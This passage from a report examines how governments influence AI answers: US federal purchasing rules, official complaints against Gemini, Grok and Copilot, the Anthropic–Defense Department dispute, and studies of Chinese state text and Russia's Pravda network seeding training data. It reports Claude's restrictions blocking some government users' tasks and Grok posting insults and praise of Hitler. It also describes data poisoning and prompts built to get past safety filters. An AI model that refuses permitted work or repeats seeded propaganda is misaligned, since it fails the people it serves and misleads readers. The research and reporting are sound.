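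Compliance with the order depends mainly on disclosure. The order forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It also instructs the budget office to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing their instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor may keep a contestable policy on gender, for example, if it discloses the policy, but a Chinese company could not keep an answer about separatism by disclosing the instruction that produced it.

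The other points of pressure are weaker than in China. The memo sets no list of questions and no pass mark, so a vendor can choose which bias test to report. Each agency judges the evidence for itself, and there is dispute over whether anyone can score neutrality. The memo doesn't restrict training data, though an agency may ask what a developer did in training that would affect factual accuracy. The main pressure is financial. Agencies should make the disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

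As part of these disclosures, an agency may ask whether a developer altered a model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answer would reveal changes made for China, the European Union or California, but not changes made to please the federal government. The buying agency might not know about the latter if another part of the government had asked for them.

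The memo does not bind national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military command, although agencies are encouraged to apply its principles there where practicable. It exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, though agencies should check them first. It also does not govern the development of testing methods for general use, so it gives no authority over NIST's general benchmarks.

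Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. They must put the terms into new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before extending those. The memo doesn't require an agency to publish what vendors disclosed, what staff reported or why it rejected a model. An agency could therefore pursue complaints about slant in one direction and ignore complaints about the other, leaving little public record of it. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

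### The federal risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify what might go wrong with an AI system. The White House published America's AI Action Plan on the same day as the order. The plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but it set no deadline.

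This puts pressure on the definition of a risk. The government argues that such terms brought one side's politics into a technical document, and that officials can use the word "misinformation" to discredit opinions they dislike. Both points have some merit, but a model can also give false information about a vaccine or the date of an election, and the order issued that same day requires truthful answers. An accurate replacement such as "false factual claims" would avoid the contested word and still cover the risk. Deleting the reference without replacing it would remove the risk from the list that many organisations use to decide what to test.

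The framework is voluntary, so a company may keep testing for any risk that NIST removes. An edit would matter more if agencies or courts used the framework to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, because the company could then neglect the deleted risks and still claim to have followed federal advice. All three subjects belong to the agenda of the president's opponents. A revision prompted by general concern about politics in technical guidance would also have included a search for language that favoured his side.

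### The American case, and the replies to it

The strongest part of the American case is that private developers made political choices first. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. It cites another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. On this view, the government is undoing a distortion. It is also acting as a customer, who may refuse a product that gives wrong answers. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

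These examples describe real faults, and asking for an accurate picture of a medieval pope is not partisan. An opponent can reply that they all show bias in the same political direction. The order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no other. Its description of DEI includes the "suppression or distortion" of facts about race and sex, which any honest tester would count as an error, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts are partly factual claims, which researchers can test and some of which they dispute. A model that accurately reports the evidence for unconscious bias, along with the criticism, meets the first principle, but an official could still object to the concept itself. In Douglas's terms, a value would then play a direct role by ruling out a conclusion regardless of the evidence.

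The memo's neutral wording addresses part of this objection, and the disclosure provision addresses more of it. But vendors that want federal business still have an incentive to adjust their models before anyone asks, because they know which complaints the president considers important. The memo allows agency-specific instructions on top of the ordinary model, so a company need not change what the public receives, though it may prefer to maintain one version.

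The American texts partly pass the reversal test. The principles would apply equally to a model with a conservative slant, but the order's definitions and examples would not. Only seeing how an agency enforced the rules against a model that favored the president's views would show which of them governs.

### How far the two regimes are comparable

Both governments use vague terms and describe their own preferences as the absence of bias or harm, but the consequences are very different. China blocks Western chatbots and requires domestic ones to satisfy the regulator, so its rules determine what the public may use. In the United States, a company that sells nothing to the federal government has no duties under the order, and anyone may use its model.

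The penalties differ as much. Under Article 21, a Chinese provider faces warnings, public criticism or an order to make corrections. If it refuses or the case is serious, it faces suspension of the service. Some violations can lead to criminal charges under other laws. An American vendor that doesn't fix a fault within a reasonable period risks losing its contract and having to pay for the product's removal. That could be severe for a company that depends on federal sales, but the company could still sell the same model to other customers.

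Vague rules do more harm in China because a company that misjudges what damages the nation's image may lose its whole domestic market, so it has good reason to block too much. An American company unsure what counts as an ideological dogma can disclose its policy and ask the agency. This works only while agencies accept disclosure in good faith, and the order leaves them some discretion.

Neither text gives a company much basis for an appeal. The Interim Measures let users complain about a service, but they contain no appeal procedure for a provider that fails its assessment. Chinese administrative law in principle allows companies to request a review of an official decision or to sue, but a company that has had to guess why it failed would find it hard to argue its case. The American order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A vendor that loses a contract can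 still use the ordinary procedures for contract disputes, which end in courts that the president does not control. The vendor could rely on its written contract, and the agency would have to defend its reasons for ending it.

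## Case reports: governments objecting to particular AI answers and company policies

A government can also pressure an AI company without writing AI rules. Officials can complain about one answer, open an investigation, block content or threaten a contract. The complaint is usually public, but the company can respond in private.

### India and Gemini

In February 2024 a user of the social network X asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts described Modi's policies that way. Nover's *A warning from India* recounts that it cited the ruling party's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. Gemini gave no clear answer to similar questions about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's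 response on Modi* (2024).

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister of state for information technology, said on X that the answer broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on politics and current events. Within weeks, with a general election approaching, the government sent AI platforms an advisory. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) explains that the advisory told platforms not to permit bias or threaten the integrity of the election, and to report what they had done to comply.

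Like the reviewers in MacCoun's experiment, Chandrasekhar found a real flaw in a result he disliked. Gemini was inconsistent, since it had discussed one leader frankly and avoided the subject with two others. But he called the frank answer illegal and did not object to the evasive ones, so the easiest way for Google to satisfy him was to make Gemini evasive about all three. He would probably not have intervened if Gemini had been frank about Zelenskyy and evasive about Modi.

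### Turkey and Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its answers publicly on X. After an update that Musk announced on 6 July 2025, it began insulting people around the world, according to Balkan Insight's *Turkish Court Orders Block on X's Grok for Insulting Leaders*. Three days after the announcement, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts, but not the whole service. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, put the number of blocked posts at about 50, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities accused Grok of insulting President Tayyip Erdogan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, and that prosecutors opened an investigation.

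X said that xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it and was using feedback to update the model. But Grok had also produced posts praising Hitler that week, so xAI had reason to change the model regardless of what Turkey did.

Most governments would dislike a chatbot that abuses their citizens, and the order was not purely partisan, because Atatürk also founded Turkey's main opposition party. The order's weakness is that it rests on a law that makes insulting the president a crime. His critics lack that protection, and prosecutors can easily describe harsh but accurate criticism as an insult. But the order named a court, a legal ground and particular posts, which gives outsiders more to examine than a minister's complaint on social media.

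### Opposite complaints in the United States

In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to how chatbots had ranked Donald Trump on antisemitism. A non-profit group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five American presidents from best to worst on the issue. By Bailey's account, three of them, including Microsoft's Copilot, put Trump last, and one refused to answer. In a letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that a chatbot working from objective facts could hardly reach this result, because Trump had moved the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, had signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states, and had Jewish relatives. Google, OpenAI and Meta received similar letters, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*.

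Bailey asked whether Microsoft had designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also asked for all documents about suppressing inputs to produce a curated answer and about Copilot's unfavourable ranking of Trump. He described compliance as voluntary and gave Microsoft 30 days. But he wrote that the company's conduct fell under Missouri's consumer protection law, and he suggested that it might lose federal immunity for what he called "neutral publishers", although the federal law does not require neutrality.

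Bailey's complaint is partly fair, because a company that advertises impartial answers while secretly instructing its model to favour one party is deceiving its customers, and an attorney general may investigate that. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is largely an opinion, and Bailey listed only evidence in Trump's favour. He also requested records only on Copilot's treatment of Trump, though an inquiry into bias in general would have asked how it ranked all five presidents.

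Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had been pursuing what Platformer calls a "logically opposite" complaint, that the government had pressed AI companies to censor their models. In March 2025 he asked sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic, for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports that the request went back five years and covered efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

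In 2023 Biden's White House obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies, including one to work on avoiding harmful bias. A government can ask for that without coercing anyone, for instance because hiring software rejects qualified women. But Jordan's suspicion deserves serious consideration, because a company may find such a request hard to refuse when the same administration is preparing rules for its industry.

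A year later Jordan wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, about foreign pressure. He reminded them that his subpoenas cover their communications with European officials (House Judiciary Committee, *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*, 2026). Both requests concern governments that Jordan's party opposes or does not control. A committee worried about political pressure in general would also ask what the companies had heard from the Trump administration.

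### Persuasion and coercion in American law

American officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that the association could sue, because a regulator may not use her power over one company to punish another organisation's views. They treated four things as useful guides to whether a message amounts to a threat: the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

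The principle long predates chatbots. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). That case concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

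*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, showed how hard such a case is to bring. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused Biden officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing it before officials approached them, so the users could not show that the government had caused particular removals. The court therefore never decided whether the officials had coerced anyone. Bailey nevertheless told Microsoft that the litigation had uncovered unlawful suppression, relying on a trial judge's findings. The Supreme Court had said that many of those findings appeared to be clearly wrong.

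Bailey's letter has several signs of coercion under *Vullo*. He could sue Microsoft, he named the law he might use, and he mentioned that the company could lose immunity. But he asked for documents, not a better ranking, and attorneys general routinely send such requests.

A court would also have to decide whose speech the letter threatened. In *Vullo* it was plainly the association's, but American law has not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. Developers can argue that they choose a model's training material and write its instructions, much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and that readers have a right to receive information. Opponents can argue that nobody at the company chose, or even foresaw, the particular sentence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.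 Companies also have reason to be careful with the editor argument, because if Copilot's ranking is Microsoft's own speech, Microsoft will find it harder to deny responsibility for libel in Copilot's answers.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The largest American dispute so far was about how the military could use a model, so it is only partly comparable. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

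On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

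The government's main argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two of the three judges held on 25 September that the department had ample grounds to exclude Claude. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that its use in an ongoing military operation abroad had led to a dispute.

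A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds the evidence of risk very thin. The refusals had occurred at the CDC, which used the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation. Once Claude was running on the military's systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any comparable model, and was still negotiating a contract the day after the designation.

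The rulings differ partly because Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws. The law before Lin defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. Lin was also ruling on Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She agreed that the department was free to choose its own supplier, but the order and the ban went much further than that.

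On free speech, though, the two courts disagreed about the same events. Both in effect applied a form of the reversal test, asking whether the department would have acted as it did if Anthropic had refused without criticising it. The appeals court thought it would have. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which the majority points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted only when talks failed. Lin disagreed, relying on a four-page justification in which the department itself said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

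The appeals court's chronology is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the department. But it can't rule out that criticism affected the punishment, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism. The justification memo is more direct evidence that it did, since officials had no need to mention the press if only the contract mattered. Most likely, the refusal started the dispute and the publicity made the response harsher.

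The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion, and she did not address the question of speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Both courts treated Anthropic's public advocacy as protected speech, but that does not settle whether Claude's answers are protected too.

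### Detecting silent compliance

Officials may not need to threaten the next company. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Those suppliers may have had none, or they may have thought it wiser to keep quiet. After the designation, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how associating with it might hurt them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic and the associations both had an interest in describing the damage as large, but the partner did switch models.

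A company that softens its model's answers to avoid trouble leaves much less evidence than one that loses a contract. Developers retire old versions, so outsiders may have nothing to compare, and they change their models for many reasons, so an innocent explanation is nearly always available. In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit its chatbot's answers about elections. In March 2024, soon after Chandrasekhar's complaint, it began restricting Gemini's answers about the Indian election. The timing looks like compliance, but the complaint may have broadened a restriction already planned or had no effect at all. Anyone trying to prove that a government influenced a chatbot would face the problem that defeated the users in *Murthy*.

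Screenshots can't show whether an official's letter changed a chatbot's answers, because a model's answers vary anyway. Testers would need to ask a fixed set of questions many times, starting before any complaint, and keep the dated answers. They would also need controls. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of questions about a president before the letter and 40% afterwards, while its refusals on comparable questions about other leaders rise from 10% to 15%. Refusals about the president have then risen by 25 percentage points more than refusals about the others. With 200 independent answers of each kind in each period, chance could account for about 10 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. If chatbots whose makers received no letter showed no such change, the letter would be a likely cause.

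This method works badly when a company changes its model's answers before anyone complains, because testers have no letter to date the change from. They could instead compare companies that have more to lose, such as those that sell to the federal government, with companies that have less, before and after the July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. The two groups differ in other ways, so the result would be suggestive at best.

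Internal records would be more convincing because they could show the motive as well as the change. An instruction to graders might mention a minister's complaint, or an email might say that a refusal will help win a contract. Employees could disclose such records, and courts or legislators could demand them. Jordan's committee, for example, says it has already obtained thousands of internal documents from technology companies about European pressure.

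## Corpus studies and training experiments: how political content gets into AI models

Government influence that reaches a model through text on the open web leaves no trace in the AI company's emails or grading instructions, so researchers have to look for it in the training text and in what models learn from that text.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six linked studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

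### State text in a training corpus

The researchers started with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media. One holds about 530,000 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed from central government scripts. The other holds about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

They searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Chinese portion of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sequences). Two assistants then read a sample of pairs. Just above the threshold, one judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying and the other 95%, so a few of the weakest matches may be coincidences.

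About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

The matched documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts copies of the state's text from anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded those sites would still take in most of the matched documents.

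CulturaX can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, because outsiders don't know exactly what their training data contains. The researchers therefore tested what the companies' models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The GPT and Claude models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

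The state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, only about 6% of the state openings had a single possible ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. If a model completes a state phrase, its training data therefore probably included that phrase, though perhaps in a foreign article that quoted it.

### The training experiment

A model can memorise a slogan without giving answers that agree with it, so Waight and colleagues also tested whether state text changes a model's answers. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model with 13 billion parameters. Its training data contained very little Chinese, and therefore almost no Chinese state media.

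The researchers continued pretraining three copies of the model, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated media. All three copies then received the same brief post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

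For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared a copy's answer with that of the base model, which had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the copy's answer about 50% of the time. When the copy had been trained on only 6,400 scripted articles and the questions were in Chinese, GPT-4o chose the copy's answer almost 80% of the time.

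That figure is hard to interpret without the comparison corpora, because the scripted news might have shifted the model for other reasons. People may write more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, so any Chinese text could have had this effect. The ordinary web pages did make answers more favourable, but by less than the scripted news did. The scripted articles might also have covered happier events. Unscripted news on similar subjects also had a smaller effect, so the government's wording seems to matter as well as the choice of topic. The subjects were only loosely matched, using categories as broad as "business and finance", so some difference in subject matter probably remained.

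When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The copies trained on news did not always give answers more favorable to the government. When asked about local elections, the copy trained on web pages described them as fair and invented a multi-party system, while the copy trained on unscripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

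The experiment shows that state text can shift a model, but it doesn't measure how far such text has shifted ChatGPT or Claude. Llama 2 13B is small, and the researchers trained it with a method that updates far fewer parameters than full pretraining. The state text also came last, and models tend to retain recent material better. Post-training in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but even smaller model. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were.

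The effect spread to other languages in proportion to how much of their script they share with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean. If commercial models learn in the same way, they should describe China more favorably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a Chinese prompt and one to the same prompt in English. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants could not tell which was which. On questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance.

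When language models judged the answers to a larger set of questions, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, which might have biased the results, but correcting them against human judgements changed little. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

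The pattern held for questions that real people had asked. The researchers took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. In half of the ChatGPT conversations where users raised Chinese politics, they wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, so any slant could reach readers who never used it.

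A gap between languages could have other causes. Chinese writers may sincerely approve of their government, or a company may have post-trained its model differently in Chinese. Censorship also removes criticism from the Chinese web, which would have much the same effect as adding praise. The training experiment shows that the state's own text is a plausible cause, but not how much of the gap each cause explains.

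For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media would dominate text in that language. They gave four models 4,941 prompts about those countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government and institutions when prompted in its national language. For the countries with the freest press, the models' answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language.

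The result held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish, and mostly held with Chinese. It did not appear in questions about the United States and China, so the models were not simply more polite in some languages. The result is still a correlation across 37 countries, regardless of the number of prompts. Countries without a free press differ from the rest in many ways, including how much their citizens write online and what they dare to say.

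### Newer models

The models in these audits are now old, so the researchers repeated three of the studies on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The project's *Model Audit* page reports that all nine models tested were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six models judged the answers, so that no company's answers were judged only by its own model.

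The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because it already praised China's political system in English. The method therefore can't detect a model that is equally slanted in both languages, and a developer could close the gap by making the English answers worse.

*Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also holds in the newer models. Both replications exclude questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which the original studies kept. In the original studies, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so excluding these questions removes a distortion, but the remaining questions may be less sensitive.

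*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete the state phrases more often than older ones did. Changes in the method may explain part of the increase. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. They applied the looser matching to the old models' answers too, but those answers were shorter.

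### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues think China's influence on foreign models has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government scripted its newspapers for Chinese readers, and many of the articles were published years before ChatGPT. The reversal test doesn't apply here, since no official intervened in anyone's model.

The economics of news make the effect stronger. State outlets often publish for free because they don't need the revenue, while independent newspapers put their work behind paywalls, and some, such as the New York Times, have sued to keep it out of training data. Even a developer with no political aim will therefore collect relatively more state text. The researchers also tested models on national vaccination schedules and found signs that public health agencies influence answers in the same way. Any institution that publishes a lot of uniform text in a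 language with little other text could probably influence models this way.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, appears to be seeding AI models with political content deliberately. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argue that it targets chatbots rather than human readers. They cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan may have exaggerated, since propagandists have good reason to overstate their influence to officials who might pay them.

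Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The company tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real response in 18%.

In April 2025, a few weeks after that report, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found much less. Researchers sent 13 prompts to four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Nearly all the Pravda citations were in response to prompts about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories.

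They attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot searching the web finds mainly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using some prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The breakdown Gizmodo reported does have a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the answers without seeing them.

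The two explanations are compatible. A network that invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a topic and supplies the only articles on it. The studies disagree instead about how often an ordinary user would come across the result. Neither study's rate can settle this, because each depends on which questions the researchers chose. The Harvard study discloses more about its choices, but its 13 prompts are a very small sample.

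Later results depended heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda group under European sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

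Many of these failures probably come from web searches. A company can stop a chatbot from retrieving a known site, but it can't easily remove a claim that a model has learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) therefore looked for the network in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even so, 40,000 pages would be only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which contains about two billion.

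Nobody has yet shown that a model learned from those pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The archive held only empty pages from several sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, because their articles load through a script that the crawler doesn't run.

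DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. The first claim is true only in that the RT article got into the training data. The second goes beyond the evidence, because a model may train on a false article alongside a hundred that debunk it. So far, the success of seeding seems to depend heavily on luck and web design.

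### Filtering out a government's text

Developers can filter state text out before training, but they have to decide whose text to remove. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and removed Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russia suppresses views that contradict the state, so unfiltered Russian text would give the model a one-sided picture.

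The argument is sound, and the developers disclosed what they did. But the same argument applies to any country that censors its press, and they applied this extra filtering only to Russian. Filtering by topic could also remove what independent Russians write about the war. And when a developer filters by a sanctions list, a government has helped to choose the model's training data, even if it drew up the list for other reasons.

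In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open-weight models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. They found that the mix of training text, the languages it covered and the form of the question mattered more than where a model came from. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most.

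### How refusals pass from one model to another

Political content can also enter a model from another model. Many developers save money by starting from an open-weight model and training it further. The new model keeps the original's refusals unless the later training changes them.

Other developers use distillation, in which they collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and train a "student" model to reproduce them. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers, and 500 are refusals because the questions touch on Chinese politics. The developer trains the student on those refusals along with the other answers, so the student learns to decline similar questions, even if the developer has never read the rule behind the refusals.

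A developer can search training data for phrases such as "I can't discuss this" and delete those examples. A fluent answer that repeats the official position is much harder to find because it looks like any other answer. Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, can also turn an external filter into a lasting part of the student. The teacher may be able to answer a question that its developer's filter blocks, but the student learns the refusal in its own parameters.

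*Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found in its tests that developers who built on Chinese models had trouble removing the official guidance embedded in them. This evidence concerns models built directly on Chinese ones, not models distilled from them. Further training can often undo a refusal, but a developer has to know which topics to check, and one building a customer-service tool has little reason to ask it about Tiananmen Square.

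### The censor's toolkit

A developer can use the same technique to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb or from discussing a massacre. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, is therefore also building tools for censors. The methods work for any values, so each improvement helps governments that want to suppress criticism as well as companies that want to prevent harm.

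Ball and Hackemann compare the methods by cost and depth. Filtering the training text is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model can't report a fact missing from that text unless someone supplies it later. Post-training is cheaper and its effects last, though further training or a clever prompt can get around them. Hidden instructions and output filters cost almost nothing but leave the underlying information in the model. Ball and Hackemann also warn that a company may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users to save the expense of separate versions.

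The best reply is that censors don't need alignment research. China censored websites long before chatbots existed, and it blocks Western models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. A government without precise tools would probably ban more. China's limit on needless refusals, for instance, is practical only because companies can train a model to distinguish between questions. No one knows how to build a method that can make a model withhold a nerve agent recipe but can't be used to make it withhold historical facts.

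This is a good argument against stopping the research, which Ball and Hackemann don't propose, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. Precision makes censorship harder to notice, because readers can tell when a website is blocked but not when a smooth answer has been slightly altered. Better methods also make models resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Jailbreaks help criminals, but they are also one of the few ways for people in censored countries to get forbidden answers, and developers can't strengthen a model against one group without strengthening it against the other. Developers could accept what Ball and Hackemann ask for, including disclosure of training methods to independent auditors and standard tests for suppressed information, without giving up any safeguards.

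## Audits of deployed models: refusals, omissions and false answers

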